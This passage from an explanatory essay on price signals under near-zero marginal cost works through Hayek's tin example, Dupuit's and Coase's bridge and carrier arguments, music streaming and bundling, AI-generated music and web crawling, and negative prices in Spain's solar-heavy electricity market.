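# Price signals when automation drives marginal cost towards zero

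## What prices do, and what changes when an extra unit costs almost nothing

In a market economy, prices largely determine where steel, land, electricity and labour go. If one firm can earn more from a tonne of steel than other firms can, it will outbid them for it, and nobody has to order that the steel go there. In economics, a price signal is what buyers and sellers can learn from a price about how scarce a thing is and how much other people want it.

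In the usual account of price signals, making more of a good costs something. But marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, is close to zero for some goods, such as a digital recording or electricity from a solar farm that has already been built. Some forecasters expect AI and robots to bring it close to zero for most other goods too. In such an automated economy, where machines do nearly all the work that people do now, land, energy and compute (the processing capacity that trains and runs AI systems) would still be limited. It is unclear whether market prices could still direct those limited inputs to their best uses, and what could replace prices if they could not.

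Economists have argued about a small version of this problem since the 1840s, mostly over bridges and railways, which cost a lot to build but almost nothing for each extra use.

### Tin, and the price of a scarce input

The best-known account of price signals is the economist Friedrich Hayek's example of tin, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). Suppose a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or one of the sources of supply disappears. The few people who know of the change directly redirect some tin towards the more urgent use. This leaves a gap elsewhere, which others notice and fill from further off. As this happens, the price of tin rises, and users who have heard nothing about the cause use less of it. Some switch to substitutes, so the prices of those substitutes rise too, as do the prices of things made from them. A canning firm on another continent does not need to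 know whether a mine flooded or a new industry started, because the right response is the same in both cases.

Hayek meant this as part of a case against central planning, but the claim about prices is fairly modest by itself. He held that people would move in the right direction, though they would not necessarily all get it exactly right, and that prices guided them less well the more rigid they became.

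Hayek also argued that a single mind with complete information about an economy would still need something like prices. To avoid rethinking the whole plan after every small change, it would have to give each scarce resource a number summarizing how much depended on it. Economists now call this number a shadow price. It measures how much more of the goal one more unit of the resource would achieve, whether or not anyone trades it.

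Suppose a country has 100 tonnes of tin a year. Solder makers can use up to 60 tonnes and produce 9 in value from each. Can makers can use another 60 tonnes at a value of 5 each, and toy makers can use 30 at a value of 2 each. The best plan gives 60 tonnes to solder and the remaining 40 to cans. One more tonne would go into cans and add 5, so the shadow price of tin is 5. That is also the opportunity cost (the value of the best alternative given up) of putting a tonne into toys, which would produce only 2. If a mine closes and only 50 tonnes remain, all of it should go into solder, and the shadow price rises to 9. Competition among buyers would bring the market price to the same figures without anyone drawing up a plan.

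The example also shows where the owners of limited things get their income. If a tonne of tin costs 1 to dig up and sells for 5, the mine's owner collects 4 above the cost of digging, which is called a scarcity rent. This rent would disappear entirely only if the country had more than 150 tonnes, enough for every use anyone has for tin.

### Goods that are expensive to start and cheap to repeat

Tin is a rival good, because a tonne in one factory isn't available to any other. Electricity and land are rival too. A recording or a design is non-rival, because any number of people can use it at once without loss. An uncrowded bridge is nearly non-rival, since pedestrians don't get in each other's way until there are too many of them.

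Low marginal cost and non-rivalry often go together, but they are different properties. Solar power at noon costs nothing extra to produce but is still rival, because a kilowatt-hour that heats one kettle cannot heat another, whereas a recording can serve everyone who wants it. A solar farm may have power to spare on a bright day, but by evening some people must go without or pay for another source.

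Recordings, bridges and solar farms do share a large fixed cost, which someone must pay before the first unit exists and which stays the same however many units are made. If the fixed cost is *F*, the marginal cost is a constant *c* and the number of units is *q*, then total cost is *F* + *cq*. Average cost is *F*/*q* + *c*, which falls as *q* grows but always stays above *c*. A producer that charges *c* per unit takes in *cq* and therefore loses *F*, however many units it sells.

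### The toll bridge

Suppose a bridge costs 120 to build and one more crossing costs nothing. A hundred people would each like to cross once. Fifty would pay up to 3, and the other fifty up to 1. Economists call that maximum a person's willingness to pay, and it depends on how much money the person has as well as how badly they want to cross. With no toll, all hundred cross and the total benefit is 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200. That is 80 more than the bridge cost, but the owner receives no revenue.

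| Charge | Crossings | Revenue | Total benefit | Benefit minus cost | Revenue minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 100 | 0 | 200 | 80 | −120 |
| 1 for everyone | 100 | 100 | 200 | 80 | −20 |
| 2.40 for everyone | 50 | 120 | 150 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 for everyone | 50 | 150 | 150 | 30 | 30 |
| 1.40 for half, 1 for the rest | 100 | 120 | 200 | 80 | 0 |

With a toll of 1, everyone still crosses, but revenue falls 20 short of the cost. Any single toll that covers the cost has to be at least 2.40, and at that price half the public does not cross. They lose 50 of benefit, which neither the owner nor the other travellers gain. That benefit is wasted, since letting them cross would have cost nothing.

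The French engineer Jules Dupuit worked through the same problem in *On the Measurement of the Utility of Public Works* (1844), using a table for an imaginary footbridge that carries 2,080,000 crossings a year when it is free. He valued those crossings at 102,000 francs. A toll of 5 centimes would cut them to 770,000. The collector would then take 38,500 francs, the remaining walkers would keep 27,500 francs of benefit beyond what they paid, and 36,000 francs of benefit would be lost because people no longer made the other crossings. On a real bridge in Paris, the Pont des Arts, the toll was 5 centimes, and people who valued the crossing at less than that walked round by the Pont Neuf. Dupuit also showed that for small tolls the loss grows with the square of the toll, so doubling the toll roughly quadruples the loss.

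Later economists often wrongly credited Dupuit with the conclusion that such a bridge should be free. Ekelund (1968), in *Jules Dupuit and the Early Theory of Marginal Cost Pricing*, went back to the original writings and found that Dupuit wanted tolls to cover upkeep and interest, and thought that an enterprise's need for a subsidy showed it was a bad idea. In one of the examples that Ekelund reproduces, a bridge costs 150,000 francs. A private company would set the toll at 5 francs and collect 16,500 francs a year. A government that wanted only 4 per cent interest and something for maintenance would set it at 1 franc and collect 8,000. The company's toll wastes 16,900 francs of benefit out of a possible 44,500, and the government's toll wastes 2,000.

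Covering the cost of that bridge does very little harm because a low toll is enough, whereas covering the cost of the bridge in the table does a good deal of harm. Marginal cost is negligible on both bridges, so the difference comes from how many people would pay each possible toll, compared with the size of the fixed cost.

Dupuit preferred to charge different people different amounts. *Frisch, Hotelling, and the Marginal-Cost Pricing Controversy* (2013) opens with a passage in which he says the best tariff would make each user pay in proportion to the benefit of crossing, and would let as many people cross as a free bridge would. In the mild version in the last row of the table, people who value the crossing more pay 1.40 and the rest pay 1, which shuts nobody out and still pays the builder. The two groups are hard to tell apart because anyone willing to pay 3 has a reason to pose as someone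 who would pay only 1, so sellers rely on rough signs of what a buyer would pay. Dupuit noted that bridge tariffs charged a sprung carriage more than a heavy cart, although the cart did more damage to the timbers, and that merchants sold the same goods from the same barrel as "fine" and "superfine" at very different prices.

### Hotelling's answer and Coase's reply

In *The General Welfare in Relation to Problems of Taxation* (1938), the American economist and statistician Harold Hotelling argued instead that everything should sell at marginal cost. That price would not cover the fixed costs of power plants, waterworks and railways, so he thought the government should pay those out of general revenue. As Brett Frischmann and Christiaan Hogendorn reconstruct his reasoning in *Retrospectives: The Marginal Cost Controversy* (2015), a toll above marginal cost does the same damage as a sales tax,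 because both put off buyers who would have paid the marginal cost. On this reasoning, if the state has to raise money anyway, it should use taxes that people cannot avoid by changing what they do.

Applied to the example, Hotelling's proposal would open the bridge to everyone and raise the 120 from taxes on land, railway trips at peak times, advertising, inheritance and income. Land fits the argument best, because a tax on it takes part of a scarcity rent and the land is still there afterwards. Income fits it least, since people may work less when their earnings are taxed, as Hotelling conceded the following year. In the table, a toll of 2.40 raises 120 but wastes 50 of benefit. As a rough comparison, taxes do better if they waste less than 50 in raising the same sum, or about 42 per cent of the revenue.

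Other leading economists endorsed the proposal, as the legal scholar John F. Duffy recounts, and by the mid-1940s it had appeared in some textbooks on public utilities. In 1946 the British economist Ronald Coase published the article that gave the controversy its name.

Coase imagined customers living around a central market, each at the end of a separate road. A carrier can bring a customer any quantity of goods in one trip, so the trip is a fixed cost and carrying an extra sack costs nothing. Under Hotelling's rule, carriage would be free and taxpayers would pay the carrier. Coase objected that customers would then choose where to live, and whether to buy at all, without considering what the carrier could have done for someone else. Income would also shift from taxpayers to people who buy goods with high fixed costs, and the extra taxes would cause distortions of their own.

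The most lasting objection is that if nobody pays for a trip, nobody finds out whether it was worth making. Hotelling thought that officials could estimate a bridge's benefit in advance from traffic and the length of the alternative routes, and he considered whether past investments had been wise a matter for historians. Coase replied that decisions about the next railway would be worse if nobody knew whether the last one had been worth building, and that people forecast more carefully when they expect customers to test the forecast.

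The toll-bridge figures partly support Coase. With no toll, the owner counts 100 crossings, but would count the same 100 if every traveller valued the crossing at only 0.50. The bridge would then provide 50 of benefit for a cost of 120, and should not have been built. If fifty people pay a toll of 3, their payments show that the bridge is worth at least 150. Requiring a single toll to cover the cost would therefore rule out some wasteful bridges, but it would also rule out some useful ones. If the same bridge cost 160, its benefit of 200 would still justify building it, but no single toll could raise more than 150. Coase accepted that the choice between a single price and Hotelling's scheme was not clear-cut.

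Coase's own remedy was to charge customers a lump sum to cover the carrier's trip, and then the market price for each sack. Customers who refuse the lump sum show that the service is not worth its cost to them, and those who accept it pay the true cost of every further unit. Telephone and electricity companies have long billed this way. The remedy solves the problem completely for Coase's carrier because each trip serves one household, which can be charged the whole cost.

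Coase acknowledged that a bridge is a harder case, because its cost is common to all users and no particular share of the 120 belongs to anyone. An entry pass at 1.20 per head would cover the cost if all hundred people bought one, but the fifty who value the crossing at 1 would refuse, and the pass would have to rise to 2.40, which has the same effect as the single toll. A two-part charge lets people who have paid to enter use the bridge as often as they like, but it does not by itself solve the problem of who gets in. The same is true of a recording or a piece of software with many kinds of user, which resemble the bridge more than the carrier's cart. A decade after Coase, Wiseman (1957), in *The theory of public utility price*, reviewed the pricing rules that economists had proposed by then, including two-part charges, and thought that economists had underrated the combined weight of the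 theoretical objections to them.

### Three possible failures

People who say prices stop working when marginal cost reaches zero may mean any of three things, which the toll bridge example lets us distinguish.

They may mean that prices at marginal cost do not recover the fixed cost, which is a problem of payment. Even if everyone knows the bridge is an excellent idea, no private builder will spend 120 to collect nothing. Competition makes the problem worse because rivals push the price down towards marginal cost. Dupuit imagined a second company building a bridge alongside the first and forcing it to halve its toll. More people would cross, but the gain came from the lower toll, which a rule could have achieved without the cost of another bridge. A subsidy, a legal monopoly, a subscription or a set of different prices can each fix this problem, with different side effects.

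They may mean instead that a zero price reveals nothing about what people value. This is Coase's objection, and it can apply even when funding is not a problem. A state that pays for a free bridge has covered the cost, but it can't test whether users would have paid enough to cover it. "Nothing" is slightly too strong, because people who walk to a free bridge show that the crossing is worth the walk, and planners can count or survey them. But planners still have no measure of how much more than the walk the crossing is worth, so they can't tell whether steel should go to a second bridge or to something else.

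The remaining possibility is that prices work as designed but measure the wrong thing. A price reflects a person's want only in proportion to their purchasing power, which is what they can spend from wages, ownership or transfers. Dupuit observed that a rich man might give a million for a kilogram of bread and a poor man might risk his life for it, and nobody could say which of them was hungrier. Political economy, he wrote, "only bakes bread for those who can buy it". Suppose the fifty people who would pay 1 for the bridge lose their wages and have no other income. Their willingness to pay falls to zero, so the measured benefit of a free bridge drops from 200 to 150. A toll of 3 now appears to waste nothing, although just as many people still need to cross.

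Coase set this difficulty aside by assuming that the distribution of income was already right. That is reasonable when the subject is the pricing of carriage, but much less so if wages, most people's main source of purchasing power, shrink or disappear. The difficulty does not depend on marginal cost. It affects the price of bread, land and electricity as much as the price of a crossing, and it would remain even if every fixed cost were paid and every value known.

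Each remedy solves one problem but creates or leaves another. Paying the builder from taxes covers the shortfall, but it removes the test of whether users value the bridge enough to pay for it. A toll restores that test but keeps some people from crossing. Giving the poorer half of the public more money lets their spending reflect more of what they want, but someone still has to pay for the bridge.

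### Why free outputs can have expensive inputs

Making a good free doesn't make its inputs free. The steel, labour and riverbank together cost 120 whether the toll is 3 or nothing, because their prices depend on what else people could use them for. Land under a free bridge could hold houses, so its owner will ask at least what a housebuilder would pay. An input has no value only if there is enough of it for every use, as with the 150 tonnes of tin.

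Marginal cost is the sum of what each input costs for one more unit of a good. If that unit takes *a* units of energy at a price *w* and *b* hours of labour at a wage *v*, its marginal cost is *aw* + *bv*. Automation can remove the second term. The first can become very small because each unit needs little energy (*a* is small), even if the price of energy stays the same or rises. How *w* changes depends on how much energy all the units require together, which depends on how many more units people want once they are cheap.

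Economists measure that response by the demand elasticity, the percentage change in the quantity bought for a one per cent change in price. Dupuit gives the example of a household in a hilltop town that pays an annual subscription for each hectolitre of water it draws per day. At 50 francs per hectolitre it takes one. At 20 francs it takes four and scrubs the house every day, and at 10 it takes ten and waters the garden. At 5 francs it takes twenty and fills the pond, and at 1 franc it takes a hundred and keeps a fountain running. Its total spending rises from 50 francs to 80 and then to 100, where it stays. Between 10 francs and 1 franc the elasticity is one (ignoring the minus sign), because the quantity rises in inverse proportion to the price.

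Now suppose that the only cost of water is the energy needed to pump it, and that energy starts at 1 franc a unit. The old pumps use 50 units per hectolitre, so water costs 50 francs a hectolitre and the household buys just one. New pumps use only 1 unit per hectolitre. If energy stayed at 1 franc, the household would spend 100 francs on its hundred hectolitres, which would take 100 units of energy to pump. But if the town is full of such households and has no more energy than before, there are still only 50 units for each. The price of energy has to double to 2 francs before demand matches supply. Water then costs 2 francs a hectolitre, and the household's 100 francs buys 50 hectolitres.

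The output, water, has become 96 per cent cheaper, and the input, energy, has doubled in price for the same reason. The owner of the energy supply earns twice as much for the same energy. If the household had wanted no more than twenty hectolitres of water, however cheap it became, it would have needed only 20 of its 50 units of energy, and the price of energy would have fallen along with the price of water.

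## Recorded music and software: goods that can be copied for free

A compact disc combined a rival good, the plastic, which cost a little to press, with a non-rival good, the recording. Shops could charge for the recording because most buyers had no easy way to get the music without the plastic. By the late 1990s, home computers could copy the sound from a disc and send it over the internet, so an extra copy cost roughly nothing.

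Suppose a recording cost 100,000 to make and two firms are free to sell it. If one charges 5, the other can charge 4.90 and take all the customers, so the first drops its price to 4.80. Because an extra copy costs nothing to make, undercutting stays profitable until the price reaches zero. The 100,000 doesn't slow the cuts, because it has already been spent and selling fewer copies won't recover it. Copyright normally prevents this by letting one owner stop others from selling the recording. But after Napster opened in 1999, listeners could get songs for free without a rival seller, by copying them from each other's computers, and everyone who downloaded a song could supply it to others.

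The effect on revenue was severe, though it did not last. The table gives worldwide revenue in billions of dollars.

| Year | Discs and other physical formats | Downloads and other digital | Streaming | All recorded music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 22.2 | 0 | 0 | 22.2 |
| 2014 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 13.1 |
| 2025 | 5.3 | 0.8 | 22.1 | 31.7 |

The early figures come from a chart in the Hungarian Central Statistical Office's *International Music Day* (2024), the low point from Music Business Worldwide's *10 quick (and crucial) takeaways from IFPI's Global Music Report 2026*, and the latest total from IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* (2026). IFPI, the record companies' international association, restates old figures as exchange rates move, so published peaks differ. *Global Music Business Revenues Fall Below $15 Billion* (Nicholson, 2015) gives $26.6 billion for 1999. None of these figures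 is adjusted for inflation. US consumer prices have nearly doubled since 1999, so even using the lower peak figure, the industry's revenue after inflation is still about a quarter below its peak.

Economists never agreed on how much of the fall file sharing caused. Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf, who compared downloads with album sales in 2002, found an effect they could not distinguish from zero. Stan Liebowitz argued that copying accounted for the whole decline. Legal download shops may also have contributed by selling songs singly, so that a listener who wanted one song from a twelve-song disc no longer had to pay for the other eleven.

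### How sellers got paid again

Record labels could enforce copyright against companies, even though they could not prevent millions of people from copying music at home. Any company that wanted to run a legal service with most of the world's music needed licences from the labels, which could insist on payment.

Software firms had met the copying problem earlier. Some sold programs that ran only with a special "key disk" in the drive. According to DeLong and Froomkin (1999), in *Speculative Microeconomics for Tomorrow's Economy*, this method died out in the late 1980s because it drove annoyed paying customers to competitors. Much software now runs on the seller's computers, so the user never receives a full copy. Music streaming works in much the same way. People can still find illegal copies, but most find a subscription less trouble.

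Sellers also offer several versions of the same product. In the United States in 2025, 106.5 million full subscriptions brought the recorded music industry $5.88 billion, or about $55 each, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US wholesale recorded music revenue reached $11.5B in 2025*. Limited subscriptions brought in $495 million, and free services with advertising brought in $1.79 billion. The interruptions on a free service keep people who would pay from settling for it. Removing them would cost the service almost nothing beyond the lost advertising and subscriptions, so the versions work like Dupuit's "fine" and "superfine". Sellers of stock prices did the same by offering a cheaper feed with a 15-minute delay.

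Vinyl records are also a version of recorded music, and each one is a rival good. Americans bought 46.8 million of them in 2025, which earned the industry $1.04 billion, or about $22 per record, even though nearly all the music on them was available to stream.

Subscription prices have risen even though the marginal cost of a play is still close to zero. Spotify's standard US price rose from $10.99 a month to $11.99 in July 2024 and $12.99 in February 2026. US recorded music revenue in the first half of 2026 was $6 billion, 6.9 per cent more than a year earlier, according to RIAA's *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026). Subscribers pay a fixed fee for access and nothing per song, which is close to the charge Coase proposed for his carrier. As with the toll bridge, the fee can still exclude some people, but a very large catalogue helps to reduce this problem.

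### Why one price for everything can work

Suppose there are two listeners and two songs that cost nothing to copy. One listener would pay 8 for the first song and 2 for the second, and the other would pay 2 for the first and 8 for the second.

| How the songs are priced | Copies sold | Revenue | Benefit lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 for each song | 2 | 16 | 4 |
| 2 for each song | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 10 for both together | 4 | 20 | 0 |

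Selling the songs separately earns at most 16, at a price of 8 each, and leaves each listener without a song worth 2 to them. Both listeners value the pair at 10, so a bundle at 10 earns 20 and excludes nobody. The seller does not have to know who prefers which song. The listeners gain nothing, because they pay exactly what the pair is worth to them.

Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1999) proved a general version of this in *Bundling Information Goods*. If a listener's values for *n* songs vary independently around a mean *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, the listener's average value per song has a standard deviation of *σ*/√*n*, because strong likes and dislikes cancel out. If the seller prices the bundle a little below the mean, at *μ* − *ε* per song, the share of listeners who refuse is at most *σ*²/(*nε*²). As the catalogue grows, the seller can make *ε* smaller and still lose hardly anyone. In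 the limit, the seller collects almost the whole value of the music, and both the waste and the listeners' surplus disappear.

Bundling can raise revenue without an enormous catalogue. If listeners' values for each song are spread evenly between 0 and 10, a seller who prices songs separately does best to charge 5 for each. Half the listeners then buy each song, and the seller collects half the songs' total value. Bakos and Brynjolfsson calculate that a seller who bundles 100 such songs can collect at least 79 per cent.

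For bundling to be more profitable than separate sale, copies must be nearly free. If each copy in the example cost 3, separate sale at 8 would leave a profit of 10 and the bundle only 8, because the seller would be spending 3 to supply songs that people valued at 2. The cost limit is far lower for a catalogue in which most people want very little. If 99 per cent of listeners have no use for a given song and the rest value it at anything up to 10, bundling stops paying once a copy costs more than about 0.04. Bakos and Brynjolfsson used this condition to explain why websites in the 1990s sold computer accessories one by one but sold access to thousands of articles for a single annual fee.

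The other condition is that people differ more in what they like than in how much they can spend. If one listener would pay 8 for each of two songs and another would pay 2 for each, the bundle is worth 16 to the first and 4 to the second. The best single price is 16, which earns no more than selling the songs separately and excludes the second listener. Bundling cannot average out differences in purchasing power, so sellers use student discounts and free versions to sort people by how much they can spend.

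Large bundlers also change competition. Microsoft built networking, fax and disk-compression functions into Windows that other firms had been selling separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson argue in *Bundling and Competition on the Internet* (1999) that a firm with one product may have less reason to create a new market if a large bundler can take much of the profit, while the bundler may have more reason to do so.

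### Play counts instead of prices

When the two listeners each pay 10, nobody can tell from the payments which song either of them wanted, because they would have paid the same if both had valued each song at 5. Streaming services therefore need another way to divide the money. Most pool it, keep roughly a third, and share out the rest in proportion to plays.

Suppose one subscriber plays a single song 10 times in a month and another plays a different song 90 times. Each pays 10. If the service pools this money and divides it by plays, the first song receives 2 and the second receives 18, ignoring the service's cut. If the first subscriber joined for that song and the second leaves music on while working, the song that its listener valued more earns less. Since 2021, SoundCloud has paid some artists by dividing each subscriber's money among the artists that subscriber plays, which would give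 both songs 10, but this method still treats every play on one account as worth the same.

CD sales were an imperfect signal too. A CD was a bundle, so a label that sold a million copies learned little about which of the twelve songs people had bought it for. Play counts are much better at showing which songs people want, but they don't measure how much a song matters to the people who play it. DeLong and Froomkin described the same problem in television paid for by advertising. They compared a programme that would fascinate 500,000 people with one that 30 million would watch as slightly better than staring at the ceiling. The 500,000 might outbid the 30 million if they could pay, but advertisers pay for the number of viewers, so the channel shows the second programme.

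This affects where scarce inputs go. IFPI estimates that labels spent $8.1 billion in 2024 on marketing and on finding and developing artists, more than a quarter of their revenue. Labels still compete for musicians' time, studios and advertising space, which all have ordinary prices, but how much a label can afford to bid depends largely on expected plays.

Play counts are also easy to fake, whereas faking demand to push up the price of a CD would have meant buying the discs. If a third account is added to the example, also costing 10, and its owner has a computer play their own recording 900 times, the pool grows to 30 and the recording receives nine-tenths of it, or 27. The owner makes a profit of 17, and the two real songs share the remaining 3.

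### Measuring the value of free services

A free service doesn't even have a subscription price to indicate what users think it is worth. In *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers reported experiments in which they offered people money to stop using such services.

In their main experiment, they asked American Facebook users to choose between keeping the service and giving it up for a month in return for a sum of money, which varied from person to person. To make the choice real, they told participants that they would carry out the decision of one in every 200, and they paid those who gave up Facebook only after checking that they had stayed off it. The share of users who accepted each sum gives something like a demand curve. Half the users would give up Facebook for a month for about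 $48 in 2016 and about $38 in 2017.

A larger set of surveys asked how much money people would accept to give up whole categories of service, this time without real payments. In 2017 the median person wanted $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for online maps and $168 for streamed music.

The Facebook figures deserve more trust than these, since an answer of $17,530 cost the respondent nothing. What people would accept to lose a service also differs from what they would pay to keep it. Someone with an income of $15,000 a year could honestly ask for $17,530 but could never pay it. That may be an advantage for measuring need, because a low income does not limit the answer in the same way. Still, the experiments weaken Coase's objection that a free service leaves everyone ignorant of its value. They are less helpful for deciding whether to improve a service,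 such as whether a slightly better map would be worth another hundred engineers, because they measure the value of having the service at all.

### Would competition pay creators anyway?

DeLong and Froomkin, an economist and a lawyer, thought digital goods undermined markets more generally. They argued that the case for markets assumes that sellers can keep out people who do not pay, that serving twice as many people costs at least twice as much, and that buyers can see what they are getting. Digital goods fit all three assumptions badly, and pricing a copy raises the same dilemma as the toll bridge. For ordinary goods, alternatives such as tax funding had looked clearly worse than markets, but they thought digital goods made these alternatives worth reconsidering.

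Michele Boldrin and David Levine gave the most thorough reply, in papers from the early 2000s and in their book *Against Intellectual Monopoly*. They pointed out that the first copy is scarce even when later ones are cheap, and that copying takes time. Suppose a publisher can print 1,000 copies of a book before anyone else has one to copy, and 1,000 impatient readers will pay 5 each. Ignoring printing costs, competing publishers would bid up to 5,000 for the manuscript, even if the price falls to nothing afterwards. One of their examples is nineteenth-century America, where foreign authors had no copyright but publishers still paid English writers for early access to their texts.

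Whether faster copying reduces what the author earns depends on the elasticity of demand. A publisher that can print 10,000 copies before rivals catch up will value the manuscript at 10,000 if it has to lower the price to 1 to sell them all, but at only 3,000 if it has to lower the price to 0.30. Boldrin and Levine accept that a work whose fixed cost exceeds these early earnings will not appear without some other support, but they think such works are much rarer than defenders of copyright suppose.

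Their argument is weaker for a song that anyone can copy within a minute of release, since the head start is then worth very little. But Joel Waldfogel, using critics' retrospective lists of the best albums, found in 2012 that the quality of new music had not dropped after Napster, despite the fall in revenue after 1999. The likely reason is that recording and distribution had become much cheaper over the same years, so musicians could manage on less. Free software also attracts investment even though anyone can copy it. Companies that sell services or hardware around the Linux operating system, for example, pay programmers to improve it and then let everybody copy the result.

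### When the first copy is cheap too

AI music generators have now cut the fixed cost as well. A subscriber to Suno, one of the leading generators, can type a description and soon have a finished song.

The best figures on AI-generated music come from Deezer, a French streaming service that has run its own detection software since early 2025. Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports for the company that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new music on peak days. These tracks account for only 1 to 3 per cent of plays, and up to 85 per cent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If that rate still holds, genuine plays of AI-generated tracks make up less than half a per cent of all plays.

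Deezer sells its detection software to others, so it has some interest in making the problem look large, and it cannot count tracks that the software misses. It also keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations, which must reduce how often people play them. Even so, the gap between supply and listening is very wide. The most natural explanation is how the money is shared. Somebody can spread 900 faked plays over 900 songs so that no single song looks suspicious, and making those songs now costs almost nothing.

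Honest producers have a similar incentive to add songs. Suppose listeners' spending provides a pool of 1 million and a typical song costs 10,000 to make. The average song covers its cost until there are about 100 songs. If a song costs 1 to make, the number can rise to a million. Listeners have no more time than before, so their attention becomes scarce, and the money tends to go to whoever can direct it. That could be a well-known artist, a label with a marketing budget or the service that writes the recommendations.

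Streaming services have mostly responded with rules rather than prices. Deezer has removed more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations and is adding a switch that hides them from search. It also plans to delete tracks linked to fraud and tracks that nobody has played for several months (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). A small charge for each upload would also deter mass uploading, but amateurs would pay it as well as fraudsters.

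Listeners cannot easily tell which songs are AI-generated. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that in the company's November 2026 survey, 74 per cent of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Among 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services that October, nearly 57 per cent had at least one such track. The comparison is rough because the groups are different, but this is clearly a case of DeLong and Froomkin's worry about buyers who cannot see what they are getting. Four in five survey respondents wanted labels on AI music. Human musicians' time is as expensive as ever, and without labels, listeners who would pay extra for it have no way to do so.

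Much of the fixed cost of an AI song has moved from the song to the model that generates it. Suno pays for training, and for the recordings its models learn from, partly through subscriptions, as a streaming service does. Its September 2026 models use music licensed from Warner, BMG and Believe, which receive part of its revenue on undisclosed terms, according to ArtistDirect's *Suno Launches v6 AI Music Models with Licensed Catalogs* (2026). Universal and Sony have no such deal and have sued. They claim that Suno found a roundabout way to train on unlicensed music, as Campbell (2026) reports in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*. If courts side with the labels, the owners of old recordings will earn a scarcity rent on their use as an input to new ones, but if courts side with Suno, competition between generators could push that payment towards zero.

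### Charging machines to read the web

Web publishers face a harder version of the same dispute. Most web pages are free to read and earn advertising money when people visit. An AI system can read a page once and use it to answer thousands of questions, and many of the people asking never see the page or its advertisements.

In July 2025 the internet company Cloudflare began testing a system called "pay per crawl". A website sets a price for each request, and an AI company's crawler (the program that collects pages) either agrees to pay or gets an error message instead of the page. That September a group of publishers and platforms, including Reddit and Yahoo, backed Really Simple Licensing, a common machine-readable format for stating a site's terms for AI use.

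In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), Kenneth Arrow described the basic difficulty of selling information. Buyers do not know what information is worth to them until they have it, and then they no longer need to pay. Music largely avoids this problem because people want to hear songs again. Software sellers avoid it by offering trial versions that expire. A crawler that has read a page to judge its value already has the content, so the site has to charge beforehand, and a flat price per request is the same for a major investigation as for a copied recipe.

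Suppose an article costs $500 to produce, and 50,000 readers each bring in 1 cent of advertising, which just covers it. If AI systems answer 40,000 of those readers instead, the publisher loses $400. If twenty AI companies each read the article once, the publisher would have to charge each of them $20 to make up the loss. But copyright protects an article's wording and not its facts, so another site can restate the facts and charge crawlers a cent to read its own page. The sites can then undercut each other, as sellers of the same recording would if copyright didn't stop them.

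Large publishers can avoid the problem by selling a whole archive and a stream of future articles for a fixed fee, as several have done with OpenAI. As with songs, the seller can predict the value of the bundle to a buyer more easily than the value of any single item in it. Bundling also eases Arrow's problem, because the AI company does not have to judge each article before paying. A small site has no archive worth negotiating over. AI can help it write a page for almost nothing, but if the page depends on someone attending a trial or testing a product, the site still has to pay for that person's time out of what it charges for access to the page.

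## Spain's electricity market: power that costs nothing extra to produce

Solar power has almost no marginal cost, but unlike an article on the web, it is a rival good. Spain has built enough solar farms to show what happens to prices in a market for such a good. *El 'boom' solar pierde fuelle* (Acosta, 2026) reports that developers added a record 10,105 megawatts of solar in 2025. Solar now supplies 23 per cent of the country's electricity.

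### How the last plant needed sets the price

Power plants in Spain and Portugal sell much of their output in a daily auction for the following day. For each period of that day, a plant offers a quantity and the lowest price it would accept, and buyers bid in the same way. The periods lasted an hour until October 2025 and now last 15 minutes. OMIE, the company that runs the auction, accepts offers from the cheapest upwards until supply meets demand. The last offer it needs sets the price, and every accepted plant receives that price, even if it offered to sell for less.

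Suppose demand is 30 gigawatts (GW) at all hours. Solar farms can supply 35 GW at noon and nothing after sunset. Wind farms and nuclear plants can together supply 15 GW at any time at low cost. Gas plants burn 90 euros' worth of fuel to produce each megawatt-hour (MWh), about as much electricity as a Spanish household uses in three or four months. At noon, the solar farms alone could supply more than the 30 GW demanded, so their owners undercut each other until the price reaches zero. After sunset, the wind and nuclear plants run at full output, gas plants supply the other 15 GW, and the price is 90 euros per MWh.

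A wind farm also earns 90 euros in the evening, although its marginal cost is close to zero, and it uses the difference to recover its fixed cost. Paying everyone the same price also encourages plants to offer power at their true marginal cost. A higher offer brings a small plant no extra money unless it is the last one needed, and may leave the plant idle in an hour when it could have made a profit. A company with many plants has more reason to hold some back, so this incentive depends on competition.

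Both prices in the example are accurate signals. A factory that uses one MWh less in the evening saves gas worth 90 euros. At noon the same cut would save nothing, because the solar power would go to waste.

### Why the price can fall below zero

Some power plants lose less money by paying buyers to take their electricity than by shutting down. According to the price-tracking site euenergyprices.eu, these include nuclear, lignite and biomass plants, which cannot shut down for a single afternoon. Suppose that stopping and restarting a 1,000-megawatt plant costs 60,000 euros more than the fuel it saves, and that a surplus lasts four hours. The plant would produce 4,000 MWh in that time, so staying on is cheaper if it pays buyers less than 15 euros per MWh. A wind farm that receives a subsidy of 20 euros per MWh also has reason to run at any price above −20 euros per MWh.

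In the first case, a factory that earns money from the negative price by moving a shift to the afternoon helps avoid an expensive shutdown. In the second case there is no such cost to avoid, and buyers may be paid to waste power.

Spain's day-ahead auction had its first negative price on 1 April 2024, according to Strategic Energy. Montel's *European electricity market summary Q1 2026* (2026) counts 555 hours with negative prices in 2025 and 397 in the first three months of 2026, up from 48 a year earlier. That was nearly a fifth of all hours in the quarter. Solar output had grown but demand had not, because the cold weather that raised demand in much of Europe missed Spain. Portugal had 222 negative hours, and no other European country had more than 53, according to pv magazine (2026).

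Euenergyprices.eu counted another 200 hours of negative prices in Spain in April and 267 from May to July. Trackers count differently, so these figures should not be added to Montel's. For example, Electricity Maps' *Electricity Grid Review 2025* gives 477 hours for 2025, rather than 555.

### Free afternoons and expensive evenings
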